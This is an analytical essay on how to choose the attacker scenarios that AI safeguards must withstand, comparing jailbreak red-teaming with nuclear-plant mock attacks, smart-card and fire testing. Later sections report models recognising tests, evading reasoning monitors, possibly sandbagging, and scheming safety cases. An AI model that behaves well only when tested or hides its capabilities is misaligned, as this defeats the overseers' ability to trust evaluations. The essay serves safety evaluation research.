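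Some evaluators of other products specify the tester's skill as well as the time allowed. A European standard, summarised in iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work needed for each task. Evaluators of AI systems could do the same, though they would first have to agree on what makes someone good at jailbreaking.

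The number of attackers matters too. As a rough model, suppose that equally skilled people work independently and that each is as likely to succeed in one hour as in any other. If one person needs *T* hours on average, the first of *n* people succeeds after about

*T* / *n*

hours. With *T* = 7 and 20 people, that is 21 minutes. The total effort is still seven person-hours, but the developer has much less time to notice. If skill varies, the first success will probably come from one of the best attackers, so an average over all testers would make the system look safer than it is.

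### Finding an attack and repeating it

A less obvious flaw in comparing ten minutes with seven hours is that only the ten-minute jailbreak was already public. The first figure is therefore mostly the time it takes to repeat an attack, while the second is the time it takes to find one. If the expert had published the new jailbreak, the next person might have needed only minutes.

Smart-card testers score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of carrying it out. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, compares their points system with the general Common Criteria one. In the smart-card system, more than four months of work is worth 6 points if attackers need it to find the attack, and 10 if they need it again to carry the attack out. Repeating counts for more because an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat can spread to every card of the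 same type, a kind of scaling GlobalPlatform calls "catastrophic". According to the general standard, attackers also need less expertise once somebody puts an easy tool online.

For a chatbot, the time to repeat a universal jailbreak is usually close to zero, so the smart-card method would give a low score however long the discovery took. That would be a little harsh, because chatbots can be updated and many smart cards can't. The score should reflect how many people can use the jailbreak before the developer fixes it, which an evaluator can estimate only by timing the developer's response as well as the attack. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are more like smart cards, because the developer can't fix the copies that people already have.

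### When attackers use AI

Setting an attacker's limit in hours makes sense only if the attacker's time is scarce. But an attacker can run hundreds of copies of an AI agent all night, each carrying out many steps on its own. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found that people were better than programs at breaking defences. By October 2026, Anthropic's automated red team had matched all the participants in its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks of its biological weapons filters.

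This undermines the combinations of skill, time and budget in RAND's classes. Suppose an agent is as good at jailbreaking as AISI's expert and costs $5 an hour to run (both assumptions are invented). A class 1 amateur with a $1,000 budget could then buy 200 hours of expert-level work. That is nearly 30 times as long as the expert needed for the harder model, and about five working weeks for a class 2 professional. The amateur would still lack hacking infrastructure and contacts inside the company, but skill and time would no longer separate the two classes.

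Safeguards that make the attacker's own AI system refuse to help with attacks may prevent some of this. But an attacker can use an open-weight model and cheaply remove its refusals. AISI reported in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a scenario that assumes attackers can't use AI as capable as today's best may be realistic for less than a year.

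A limit on the attacker's money works better than a limit on hours because it covers both people and computing. The evaluator must then spend that money as a sensible attacker would. In mid-2026 AISI found that standard evaluations limit how much computing an AI agent can use, and that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears. A red team that gives its agents too little computing could therefore report that a system withstood a $10,000 attacker when it had faced one with much less to spend. Because prices fall and agents improve, a scenario with a $10,000 limit also needs a date and a list of the AI tools the attacker can use.

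## What does passing a required scenario prove?

The most direct way to check whether a site can withstand a required scenario is to act it out. The NRC does this at every American nuclear power plant every three years, in mock attacks called force-on-force exercises.

### How a mock attack runs

According to a 2026 NRC background paper, inspectors spend a week touring the plant, studying its defence plan and trying out attacks on a model of the site. Advised by US special forces, they then write scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they have noticed. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers work out the details and rehearse, and the plant can object that part of a scenario is unrealistic or goes beyond the design basis threat.

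During the attack, both sides use lasers and blank ammunition, while a separate shift of guards protects the plant against real attackers. The mock attackers try to reach a target set and pretend to destroy it. The NRC rates the exercise "effective" if the guards protect the target set, "marginal" if they lose part of it and "ineffective" if they lose all of it. It rates the exercise "indeterminate" if something distorts the result, such as a serious mistake by the referees.

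The nuclear industry runs both of the teams that stage mock attacks on its power plants. Its lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), runs one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors and special forces advisers supervise both teams to limit conflicts of interest.

### What the results show

According to GAO, the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites against its strengthened threat by November 2005. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2006), a testimony to Congress, put the number at 27 by the end of March 2006. GAO considered this too few to conclude that every site could defend itself. It also read nine of the NRC's reports on mock attacks, four of which described problems or things to correct.

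The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the latest results, for 2025. The NRC planned 36 exercises, two at each of 17 power plants and one fuel factory, but cancelled three because of bad weather and a government shutdown. It rated 30 of the remaining 33 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. Eight exercises have been ineffective since 2018, with never more than two in a year. These figures don't show how much plants have improved since 2006, because an inspection can uncover problems even when the guards win.

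In an ineffective exercise, the attackers do enough simulated damage to threaten the reactor core or the spent fuel. The NRC classified the findings from all eight ineffective exercises as having "very low" significance. That rating applies to the shortcoming behind the result, which the plant must then correct, but a reader who saw only the ratings would be unlikely to realize that the mock attackers had succeeded.

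A plant's operators often learn more from failing an exercise than from passing one. If attackers reach the reactor because a door gives way too quickly, the operators know that the route works and can fix the door. If the guards win, it may be because the attackers chose a bad route or made a mistake. According to the NRC's background paper, even after two decades of improvements, exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily find in a plant's written plans.

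### Preparing for the test instead of the attack

The mock attackers are limited to the numbers, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. In one exercise that GAO observed, guards were covering a hole that the attackers had made in the perimeter. They left their posts once they had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat includes. This was reasonable in the exercise because nobody else could be coming, but in a real attack another person could have come through the hole.

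GAO concluded that a plant's ability to stop an attack depends on how closely the attack resembles the design basis threat (DBT). The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* says that good security and regular exercises should prepare a plant for an attack "equivalent to the DBT", but makes no such claim about a stronger one.

The guards may also have learned too much about particular attacks. Before one exercise, an employee on a safety tour made gestures that could have shown guards which targets the attackers would try to reach that evening. At another, guards could see attackers taking up positions inside the perimeter. The attacks GAO watched followed the same schedule of day and night exercises and usually began soon after the agreed start time. GAO didn't establish that any guard used these clues, but thought they might have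 helped. The NRC has since revised its procedures for safety tours.

AI developers can make a similar mistake without any leak. If a developer trains its filters on a red team's prompts and then invites the same team back, the filters may have learned to block little beyond that team's usual attacks. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to avoid training on the red team's attempts, except through the routine repairs they would also make after release.

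A system can pass a scenario while some of its defences go untested. A mock attack ends as soon as the guards stop it, so if they stop it at the outer fence, nobody learns whether the guards inside the buildings would have coped. AI safeguards come in layers too. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model with different safeguards switched on. With all the safeguards planned for the product, the model refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. But an early version rarely refused when SecureBio tested it with the separate biological filters off. A test of the complete product would have missed this. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time even without the filters. The robustness check in Australian fire engineering disables one system at a time for much the same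 reason.

Mock attacks at nuclear plants will soon become less independent. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the NRC commissioners' decision to give plants a bigger part in writing the scenarios. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to observe an exercise run by the plant instead of running its own. The NRC's background paper says that plant-run exercises lack three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by the NRC.

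In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), physicist Edwin Lyman called the future exercises "stage-managed" and compared them to professional wrestling. That may be too harsh, since inspectors will still watch and the commissioners want closer oversight if performance declines. But a decline will be harder to notice if the plant sets the difficulty of its own exercise.

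### What 300 failed attacks rule out

Even a perfectly independent test can include only so many attacks. Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance of succeeding, and no attempt affects another, an evaluator can apply the same formula as for a tactic missing from the record of past terrorist attacks. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate compatible with 300 failures is

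1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The true success rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of almost 1%. (Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.)

A rate of 1% sounds safe until the attacker also tries 300 times. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95%

So the red team could fail 300 times through bad luck even if an attacker who also made 300 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The table shows how many failures are needed for a more reassuring result.

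| Red-team attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance that an attacker with 300 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |

To bring the attacker's chance down to 5%, the red team must fail about 17,500 times, or 58 times for every attempt the attacker can make. An automated red team can make that many attempts, but a nuclear plant can't hold that many exercises. By the same formula, a plant that wins both of its exercises could still lose up to 78% of such attacks. Even the 33 exercises from 2025, taken together, are compatible with attackers winning about 18% of the time. Inspectors also learn about a plant from their tours and drills, not only from its score.

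All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true when attackers learn from earlier attempts. If a chatbot refuses a request but reveals which word triggered the refusal, the next attempt has a better chance. Once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it, and the success rate rises from perhaps 1% to nearly 100%.

The red team's own attempts may not be independent either. Suppose its 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and that all the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together. Then the team has effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. That limit applies only to ideas like the team's, and an attacker with a different kind of idea may have a much better chance.

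The number of failed attempts matters less than who made them. AISI argues that a red team's failure is trustworthy evidence only if there is good reason to think the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying red teamers large bonuses for evading the safeguards, dropping the weakest performers and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. AISI measures how long an attack takes, which avoids having to decide what counts as a separate attempt.

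### From jailbreaks to expected harm

A success rate or a number of hours still isn't an estimate of expected harm. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, try to get from such measurements to expected harm with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its core is an "uplift model", which calculates how much harm the AI assistant adds.

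The inputs come from three sources. Experts estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year, how long they are willing to spend on it, how likely they are to succeed without AI, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Capability tests help show how much an assistant without safeguards would improve the novices' chances. The red team then estimates how much longer attackers take because of the safeguards.

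The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. If a novice needs one month to reach a certain stage with an unprotected assistant and spends two further months on jailbreaks, the model gives that novice the same chance of success after three months. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × (average chance of success)

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average harm from a successful one, and the average takes into account how long different novices are willing to spend. The output is the difference between *R* with the protected assistant and *R* with no assistant at all. The developer compares it with a limit set in advance.

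Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the safeguards triple the time an attacker needs:

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Chance with no assistant | Chance with an unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| **Average** | | **0.6%** | **4.5%** | **1.0%** |

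With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant adds 0.39 successful attacks a year, and the protected one adds 0.04, or one every 25 years. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the protected assistant still adds 40 expected deaths a year. The safeguards remove about 90% of the added risk, but the developer may well decide that the rest is too much.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, though they think cautious estimates can compensate. The weakest is probably that a fixed number of people attempt an attack each year. The result is proportional to that number, and there are few past attempts to estimate it from. That number would also grow if a published universal jailbreak attracted new attackers. In the example, the jailbreak alone would raise the added risk from 0.04 to 0.39 successful attacks a year. If attempts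 also rose from ten to 50 a year, the total would rise from 0.10 successful attacks a year to 2.25.

### Just beyond the required level

Suppose two chatbots must each withstand 40 hours of expert attack, and both pass. If the red team continues, it finds a universal jailbreak for the first chatbot at hour 45. At that point the second chatbot answers one harmful request in ten, and the red team needs another 200 hours to make it answer most of the others. Both chatbots passed the required scenario, but the second is much safer if attackers are slightly stronger than the regulator assumed.

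Designers study beyond-design scenarios to find such differences. Nuclear engineers call it a cliff-edge effect when a small increase in an event's severity causes a sudden, much worse failure.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a cliff edge, a point beyond which a slightly larger tsunami would do far more damage. Its operator, TEPCO, had prepared it for tsunamis of about six metres, and the four reactors that flooded worst stood on ground ten metres above the sea. A wave of eight metres would probably have wrecked the seawater pumps near the shore but left the reactor buildings dry. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and then a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the buildings and disabled emergency generators, switchboards and batteries, most of which were on low floors. Backups that would have replaced one another in an ordinary breakdown failed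 together, and three reactors melted down.

One air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor survived, and the operators used it to keep the fifth and sixth reactors under control. This shows why it can be worth studying an event that nobody requires a plant to withstand. A spare generator and switchboard on higher ground cost much less than a wall against a 14-metre wave, and would also help in other emergencies. But the study is useful only if somebody acts on it. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, and had not strengthened the plant before the tsunami hit.

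GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC's commissioners had recently approved voluntary exercises in which American nuclear plants would face mock attacks stronger than the design basis threat. Such an exercise could reveal a cliff edge in a plant's security by showing whether a couple of extra attackers would get only as far as the fence or all the way to the reactor. But only plants that had clearly won their first two exercises could volunteer, so the results would provide little evidence about weaker plants, which probably have less margin.

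For AI safeguards, the most obvious cliff edge is a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by letting all the safeguards fail on a single day. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit because novices need time to carry out an attack, so a developer that restores its safeguards or restricts access within one month would stay below the limit. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers. The approach also works only for slow attacks, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker can do serious harm within a few days of getting the jailbreak, a one-month deadline is far too long.

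### When the model can tell that it is being tested

An AI model can sometimes detect a test and act differently than it would in use, unlike a wall, which behaves the same way in a fire test as in a fire. When this happens, a pass shows only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

This has become a practical problem for OpenAI. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra with a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to findings from the report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model showed more signs than before of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

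Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave a similar warning about OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo said that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given how often it recognised tests. OpenAI itself wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it secretly tried to underperform. A few days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

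Suppose the model in the 300-attempt calculation recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all 300, only the 60 it didn't recognise count as evidence, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in real use rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognises every test, the evaluator learns nothing about that rate. In practice the evaluator doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

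How much it matters if a model behaves differently in tests than in use depends on who the attacker is. If a required scenario is about people misusing a chatbot, red teamers can use the ordinary service through ordinary accounts, so the model has little information to distinguish them from customers. Separate filters also provide some of the protection. Clymer and colleagues claim in their safety case that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. They argued in 2025 that a model was unlikely to have goals that involved helping novices cause mass harm, and that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. The first reason is still plausible, but the second has become much weaker.

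The problem is far more serious if the AI system itself is the attacker. The tester wants to know whether the model would sabotage its developer given a real opportunity, but a model planning to do so would have every reason to behave well in a test. Capability tests have a related weakness, since a model that hides a dangerous ability may receive weaker safeguards than it needs.

Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic. OpenAI, for example, tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's behaviour by simulating the work that its staff give to Codex, its coding agent. A developer can also keep planting test tasks among genuine ones after release, which makes real use harder to distinguish from a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would then have to behave well most of the time.

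## How should AI evaluators choose the required scenarios?

AI evaluators can borrow most of a selection procedure from existing work. Gekker and colleagues start with the decision a test will inform, then describe the attackers, the abilities those attackers lack and a threshold for each ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for arguing that a model can't help much with cyberattacks, describes each danger as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. Murray, Quarks and colleagues list such combinations systematically and choose among them in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

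All three works are mainly about what a model can do. Deciding how strong an attacker its safeguards must withstand takes some methods from fire engineering and nuclear security as well. Together they suggest seven steps:

1. Name the decision that the test serves.
2. List the harms.
3. List the attackers who could cause them.
4. Group the attackers.
5. Keep the strongest attacker in each group.
6. Set the threat level by the size of the harm.
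7. Record every exclusion, with the reason and the party left responsible.

The AI evaluators recommend versions of steps 1 to 3. Steps 4 and 5 adapt the way fire engineers group fires into clusters and keep the one that bounds each cluster, and step 6 adapts the US Department of Energy's graded approach. The IAEA asks for the reasons in step 7. Applying the borrowed steps to AI is an inference, as is naming the responsible party. None of the sources proposes the whole procedure.

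Suppose a model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its developer wants to sell access to it but is worried about four attackers. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Attacker | People | Time | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | One, untrained | 10 hours | $100 | An ordinary account |
| Skilled individual | One professional | 40 hours | $1,000 | An ordinary account |
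| Funded group | Five professionals | 1,000 hours in total | $100,000 | Many ordinary accounts |
| Insider | One professional who works for the developer | 40 hours | $1,000 | Can change the filters' settings |

### From the decision to the attackers

The decision in the example is whether to offer the model through the developer's own service for the next year. Publishing the weights would need different scenarios. Goemans and colleagues call for more foresight in that case because nobody can recall copies of the weights.

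Gekker and colleagues also ask whether experts will interpret the results or a fixed rule will decide the verdict. A required scenario works more like a fixed rule, so its pass criterion has to leave little room for argument. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is convenient to measure, closely tied to the danger, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it.

The developer lists two harms. One is ransomware that locks up the data on a hospital's computers until the hospital pays. The other is sabotage that blacks out a region.

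No list of required scenarios can be complete, so Goemans and colleagues separate conventional cyberattacks, which evaluators can list and test, from novel ones. For novel attacks, they rely on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They point out that this could fail because harm may occur before anyone notices it, and because a developer has strong incentives not to take its own product offline.

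Combining harms with attackers can produce a very long list of scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) count 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They reduced these to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They favoured attacks that had been common, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably.

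Removing unrealistic attacks from an AI evaluation is risky because the model might make them realistic. Murray and colleagues give the example of hobby hackers, who generally can't attack critical infrastructure. An evaluator who drops that scenario at the start won't find out whether a model changes this. They partly address the problem by pairing scenarios, such as an attack on a small facility and the same attack on a large one, to see whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended targets. It would be safer to drop an attacker as unrealistic only after a capability test shows that the model doesn't help.

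### Which attackers can be dropped?

The novice, the skilled individual and the funded group all use the model through ordinary accounts, so they form one group. The insider has direct access to the filters and so belongs in a separate group.

Attacker A covers attacker B if A has the same goal and at least as much skill, time, money and access, and if the system's pass criterion against A is at least as strict. Any attack open to B is then also open to A, so a system that withstands A will also withstand B.

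Suppose a professional needs 300 hours to get past the safeguards and obtain help causing a blackout. The model withstands the skilled individual, who has 40 hours, but not the funded group. The developer then improves the safeguards until an attack takes 1,500 hours. The model now withstands the group, so the evaluator doesn't need to test the novice and the skilled individual separately.

The insider scenario has to stay on the required list, because an employee who can switch off the filters might need only two hours to carry out an attack. The group has more time and money but less access, so a safeguard that stops one may not stop the other. For example, requiring two people to approve any change to the filters would stop this insider but not the group.

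The inference fails if the pass criterion measures how much the model *adds* to an attacker's chances. Professionals can already write ransomware, so a stronger attacker may gain less from the model than a weaker one. Here are the chances of a successful ransomware attack with and without the model, before the developer adds any safeguards:

| Attacker | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Added chance | Attempts a year | Added attacks a year |
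|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 2% | 2 points | 1,000 | 20 |
| Skilled individual | 20% | 35% | 15 points | 50 | 7.5 |
| Funded group | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 4 | 0.2 |

If the criterion allowed the model to add at most 10 points, the model would pass with the funded group but fail with the skilled individual, so testing only the strongest attacker would miss the failure.

Testing only the weakest attackers would miss it too. Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the "easiest" dangers, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a model that can't help with a basic attack probably isn't dangerous elsewhere. This is a sensible place to start a capability test, but the novice in the table gains only 2 points. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across their nine scenarios in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more, so an evaluator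 can't assume that either the weakest or the strongest attacker is the worst case.

The number of attackers also matters. Each novice gains little, but novices together account for most of the added attacks because there are so many of them. Evaluators would overlook this if they based their criterion only on one attacker's chances.

An evaluator can avoid much of the trouble by first using added harm to decide which attackers matter, then testing whether those attackers can get past the safeguards. In the second step, unlike in the first, the stronger attacker covers the weaker one.

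Even then, a red team playing a strong attacker may not try what a weak one would. With 1,000 hours, it may build an elaborate attack that sets off the monitoring system and never ask the three blunt questions that would have worked. Gekker and colleagues recommend some overlap between tests, so that the result doesn't depend on one hidden assumption. A few quick, novice-style attempts would provide that overlap.

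### Setting the threat level

Clymer and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the attempts per year by the added chance of success and the harm per successful attack. An evaluator can do this calculation separately for each kind of attacker.

Suppose an attack on a hospital causes $10 million in harm, and a regulator requires safeguards against any type of attacker whose use of the model would add more than $10 million a year in expected harm. The model's help with ransomware would add $200 million a year through novices, $75 million through skilled individuals and $2 million through funded groups. The safeguards therefore have to withstand a skilled individual for 40 hours, which also covers novices, but they don't have to stop a funded group from getting help with ransomware.

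A blackout costs $5 billion. If funded groups attempt one only once in ten years, and the model raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points, it adds 0.1 × 0.05 × $5 billion = $25 million in expected damage a year. Safeguards that stop the model from helping to cause blackouts must therefore withstand such a group for 1,000 hours. The developer can make its filters very strict about power-grid controls and more relaxed about ordinary security questions, which helps the many users who work in computer security.

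Nobody has good values for these inputs. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate them for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion between them. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

The evaluator should therefore check which conclusions would hold even if an estimate were far off. Novices would still add $20 million if there were only a tenth as many of them. But if there were ten times as many funded groups, they would add $20 million through ransomware instead of $2 million, and the regulator could no longer leave them out, so that exclusion needs more evidence than the others.

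### Recording what the list leaves out

The record for the example might look like this:

| Left out | Reason | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The skilled individual covers the novice | The developer, through that scenario |
| Funded group seeking help with ransomware | The model adds about $2 million a year | Hospitals and the police |
| A hostile state causing a blackout | The model adds about $1 million a year | The grid operator and the national cybersecurity agency |
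| Thieves who copy the weights | A separate scenario set covers theft | The developer's security team |

The two accepted risks come to $3 million a year. The total matters because many small exclusions can add up to a large one, as fire engineers found with rare fires.

If nobody has accepted responsibility for a risk, the record should show that openly, because the people exposed to it would otherwise assume somebody was dealing with it.

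*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes a stricter rule. Evaluators would have to state and justify their assumptions, including that they had considered every important threat, and regulation would halt development if they couldn't. The paper concedes that evaluators can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict version of the rule might halt most frontier development immediately. Some readers would welcome that, but a regulator who wants a rule companies can follow today could instead require a written justification and let outsiders challenge it before the test.

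### One list for everyone, or one for each system?

A common list of scenarios makes results comparable and prevents a developer from leaving out an attacker that its product can't withstand. It also saves work, since companies don't each have to estimate the number of ransomware gangs.

However, AI systems differ greatly in what they can do and who can access them. A chatbot that only answers questions poses different dangers from an agent that can run programs on a company's network. A common list of scenarios written for chatbots could miss the agent's worst failure while requiring expensive tests that don't apply to it.

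A reasonable compromise is to fix the harms, attackers and threat levels for everyone, and work out the attacks separately for each system. Developers could add scenarios freely but would need the regulator's permission to remove one. This is inferred mainly from New Zealand's experience with letting engineers choose their own fire scenarios.

### Published or secret scenarios?

Secret tests are harder to cheat. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was called until February 2025, kept details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results. Developers may also train on published tests by accident. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that models trained on much of the internet may recognise any benchmark, directly or by inference from other data. Publishing a successful attack also gives it to attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark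 v1.0* (2026) gives both reasons for not releasing exact prompts and reusable templates.

But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a test is good, as with the NRC's restricted details. A developer that fails a secret test can't check whether the evaluator made a mistake, and it can't design for a requirement it hasn't seen.

Secrecy may also work less well than hoped. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of 13 benchmarks with five degrees of secrecy. Keeping some tests private narrowed the gap between a model's published score and how well it served the simulated users, but the effect varied across benchmarks.

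It makes sense to publish the harms, attackers, threat levels and pass criteria, and to keep the prompts and attack methods secret. A nuclear regulator has a good reason to hide even the threat level, because attackers who know a plant is prepared for eight people can bring nine. This reason is weaker for a chatbot, because attackers can test its safeguards from home. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends publishing totals and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the detailed evidence. AISI likewise suggests that developers publish their justification for their safeguards, with redactions if necessary.

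Developers also have secrets to protect, such as the exact settings of their filters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators inspect these in a monitored environment, with limited time and a log of everything they do. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a temporary, encrypted environment that holds both the model and the tests, hiding the model's weights from the evaluator and the prompts from the developer.

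### Absolute requirements or comparison with existing tools?

An absolute requirement limits the danger from the system itself, while a comparative one limits how much the system adds to what people can already do with other products and tools.

The best argument for comparison, which also underlies companies' clauses about competitors, is that refusing to provide something freely available protects nobody. Such refusals mostly inconvenience students and defenders.

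The best argument against it is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each new model is allowed to make attackers at most 5% more dangerous than existing models do. After ten releases, attackers could be 1.05^10 ≈ 1.63 times as dangerous as at the start, even though every model passed. The clauses about competitors can make this worse.

The risk attributed to a new model depends heavily on the baseline. Murray and colleagues compare AI-assisted attacks with a world in which attackers get no significant help from AI. That baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases a careless product, so the ten small steps would show up as one large one. But it can also lead evaluators to attribute dangers to a new model that would remain if nobody released it.

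For the worst harms, such as the blackout, an absolute requirement seems better, because a mistake would do great damage and competitors' standards are a poor guide to what is safe. Comparison is easier to defend for lesser harms, as long as the regulator publishes the baseline with a date and adds up the increases since then.

### May cost count?

Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation can restrict useful models unnecessarily and lose people's trust before a real danger appears. Suppose the filters that withstand 1,000 hours of attack also block 8% of legitimate security work, while filters that withstand 400 hours block 1%. Evaluators should consider that difference when they decide how many hours to require.

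But once people discuss cost, they may describe an attacker they can afford to defend against. This is why the GAO wanted the NRC to keep its threat analysts apart from the industry's objections.

Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their analysis and assume that someone else has already weighed them when setting the acceptable level of risk. Evaluators could treat cost the same way. The analysts would describe a group with 1,000 hours, whatever it costs to stop. A separate decision-maker could then require only 400 hours, but would have to publish the reason and say who will deal with the rest.

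### Who should choose?

The developer knows its model best and can work fastest, but it also wants to release the model. Goemans and colleagues note that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model performs poorly on, so that it looks harmless. When the evaluation tests safeguards, the same pressure could lead them to choose attackers who will fail. Developers can also decide whether outsiders check their choices. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with outside testers of its safeguards "if we deem" that a release warrants it.

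Governments have access to secret intelligence about attackers and answer to the public. But few have the necessary staff. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has far less. Most governments still leave the work to companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions, of which 90 rely on self-assessment, 30 allow an independent third party and 30 give the duty to a national authority. (Some offer a choice.)

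A standards body can bring companies, officials and researchers together and produce one list for many countries. Judging by fire engineering, the list would be stable and widely accepted but slow to change. Companies can afford to send more people to its meetings than universities or charities can, so the body would need rules to stop them from dominating.

In principle, independent evaluators have less reason to favour the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that society needs assessors without commercial ties to AI companies. But many evaluators depend on those companies for money or access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may test their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

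In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues recommend different test developers for different dangers. They want government institutes to write tests that require classified information, such as tests of detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. For tests of cyber misuse through a model's ordinary interface, they want governments to fund several outside groups, and perhaps to require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They also want governments to negotiate access for the outside groups, which would make those groups less dependent on the companies they assess.

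Their proposal concerns who writes tests, but choosing what a model must withstand also determines who bears the remaining risk. It therefore seems right for a government to choose the harms, threat levels and pass criteria, using analysts who don't negotiate with the industry. Independent evaluators could write and run the attacks. The developer would supply information, propose additional scenarios and object in writing to any required scenario it considers unrealistic. Until a government is willing to make these choices, it would be better for a standards body to make them than for each developer to choose for itself.

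Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind support part of this division. They recommend separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, possibly by using outsiders, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

### What an outside review found

An experiment with one of Google DeepMind's safety cases shows what outsiders can add. In 2025, the company published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that, to do this, a model would need at least a basic understanding of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini didn't have both.

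Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Each reviewer read the safety case alone before the group discussed it. They then worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, checked the evidence, and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

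The reviewers praised DeepMind's case as unusually explicit, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide whether to release the model or meant it only as research. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the case covered people misusing a scheming model.

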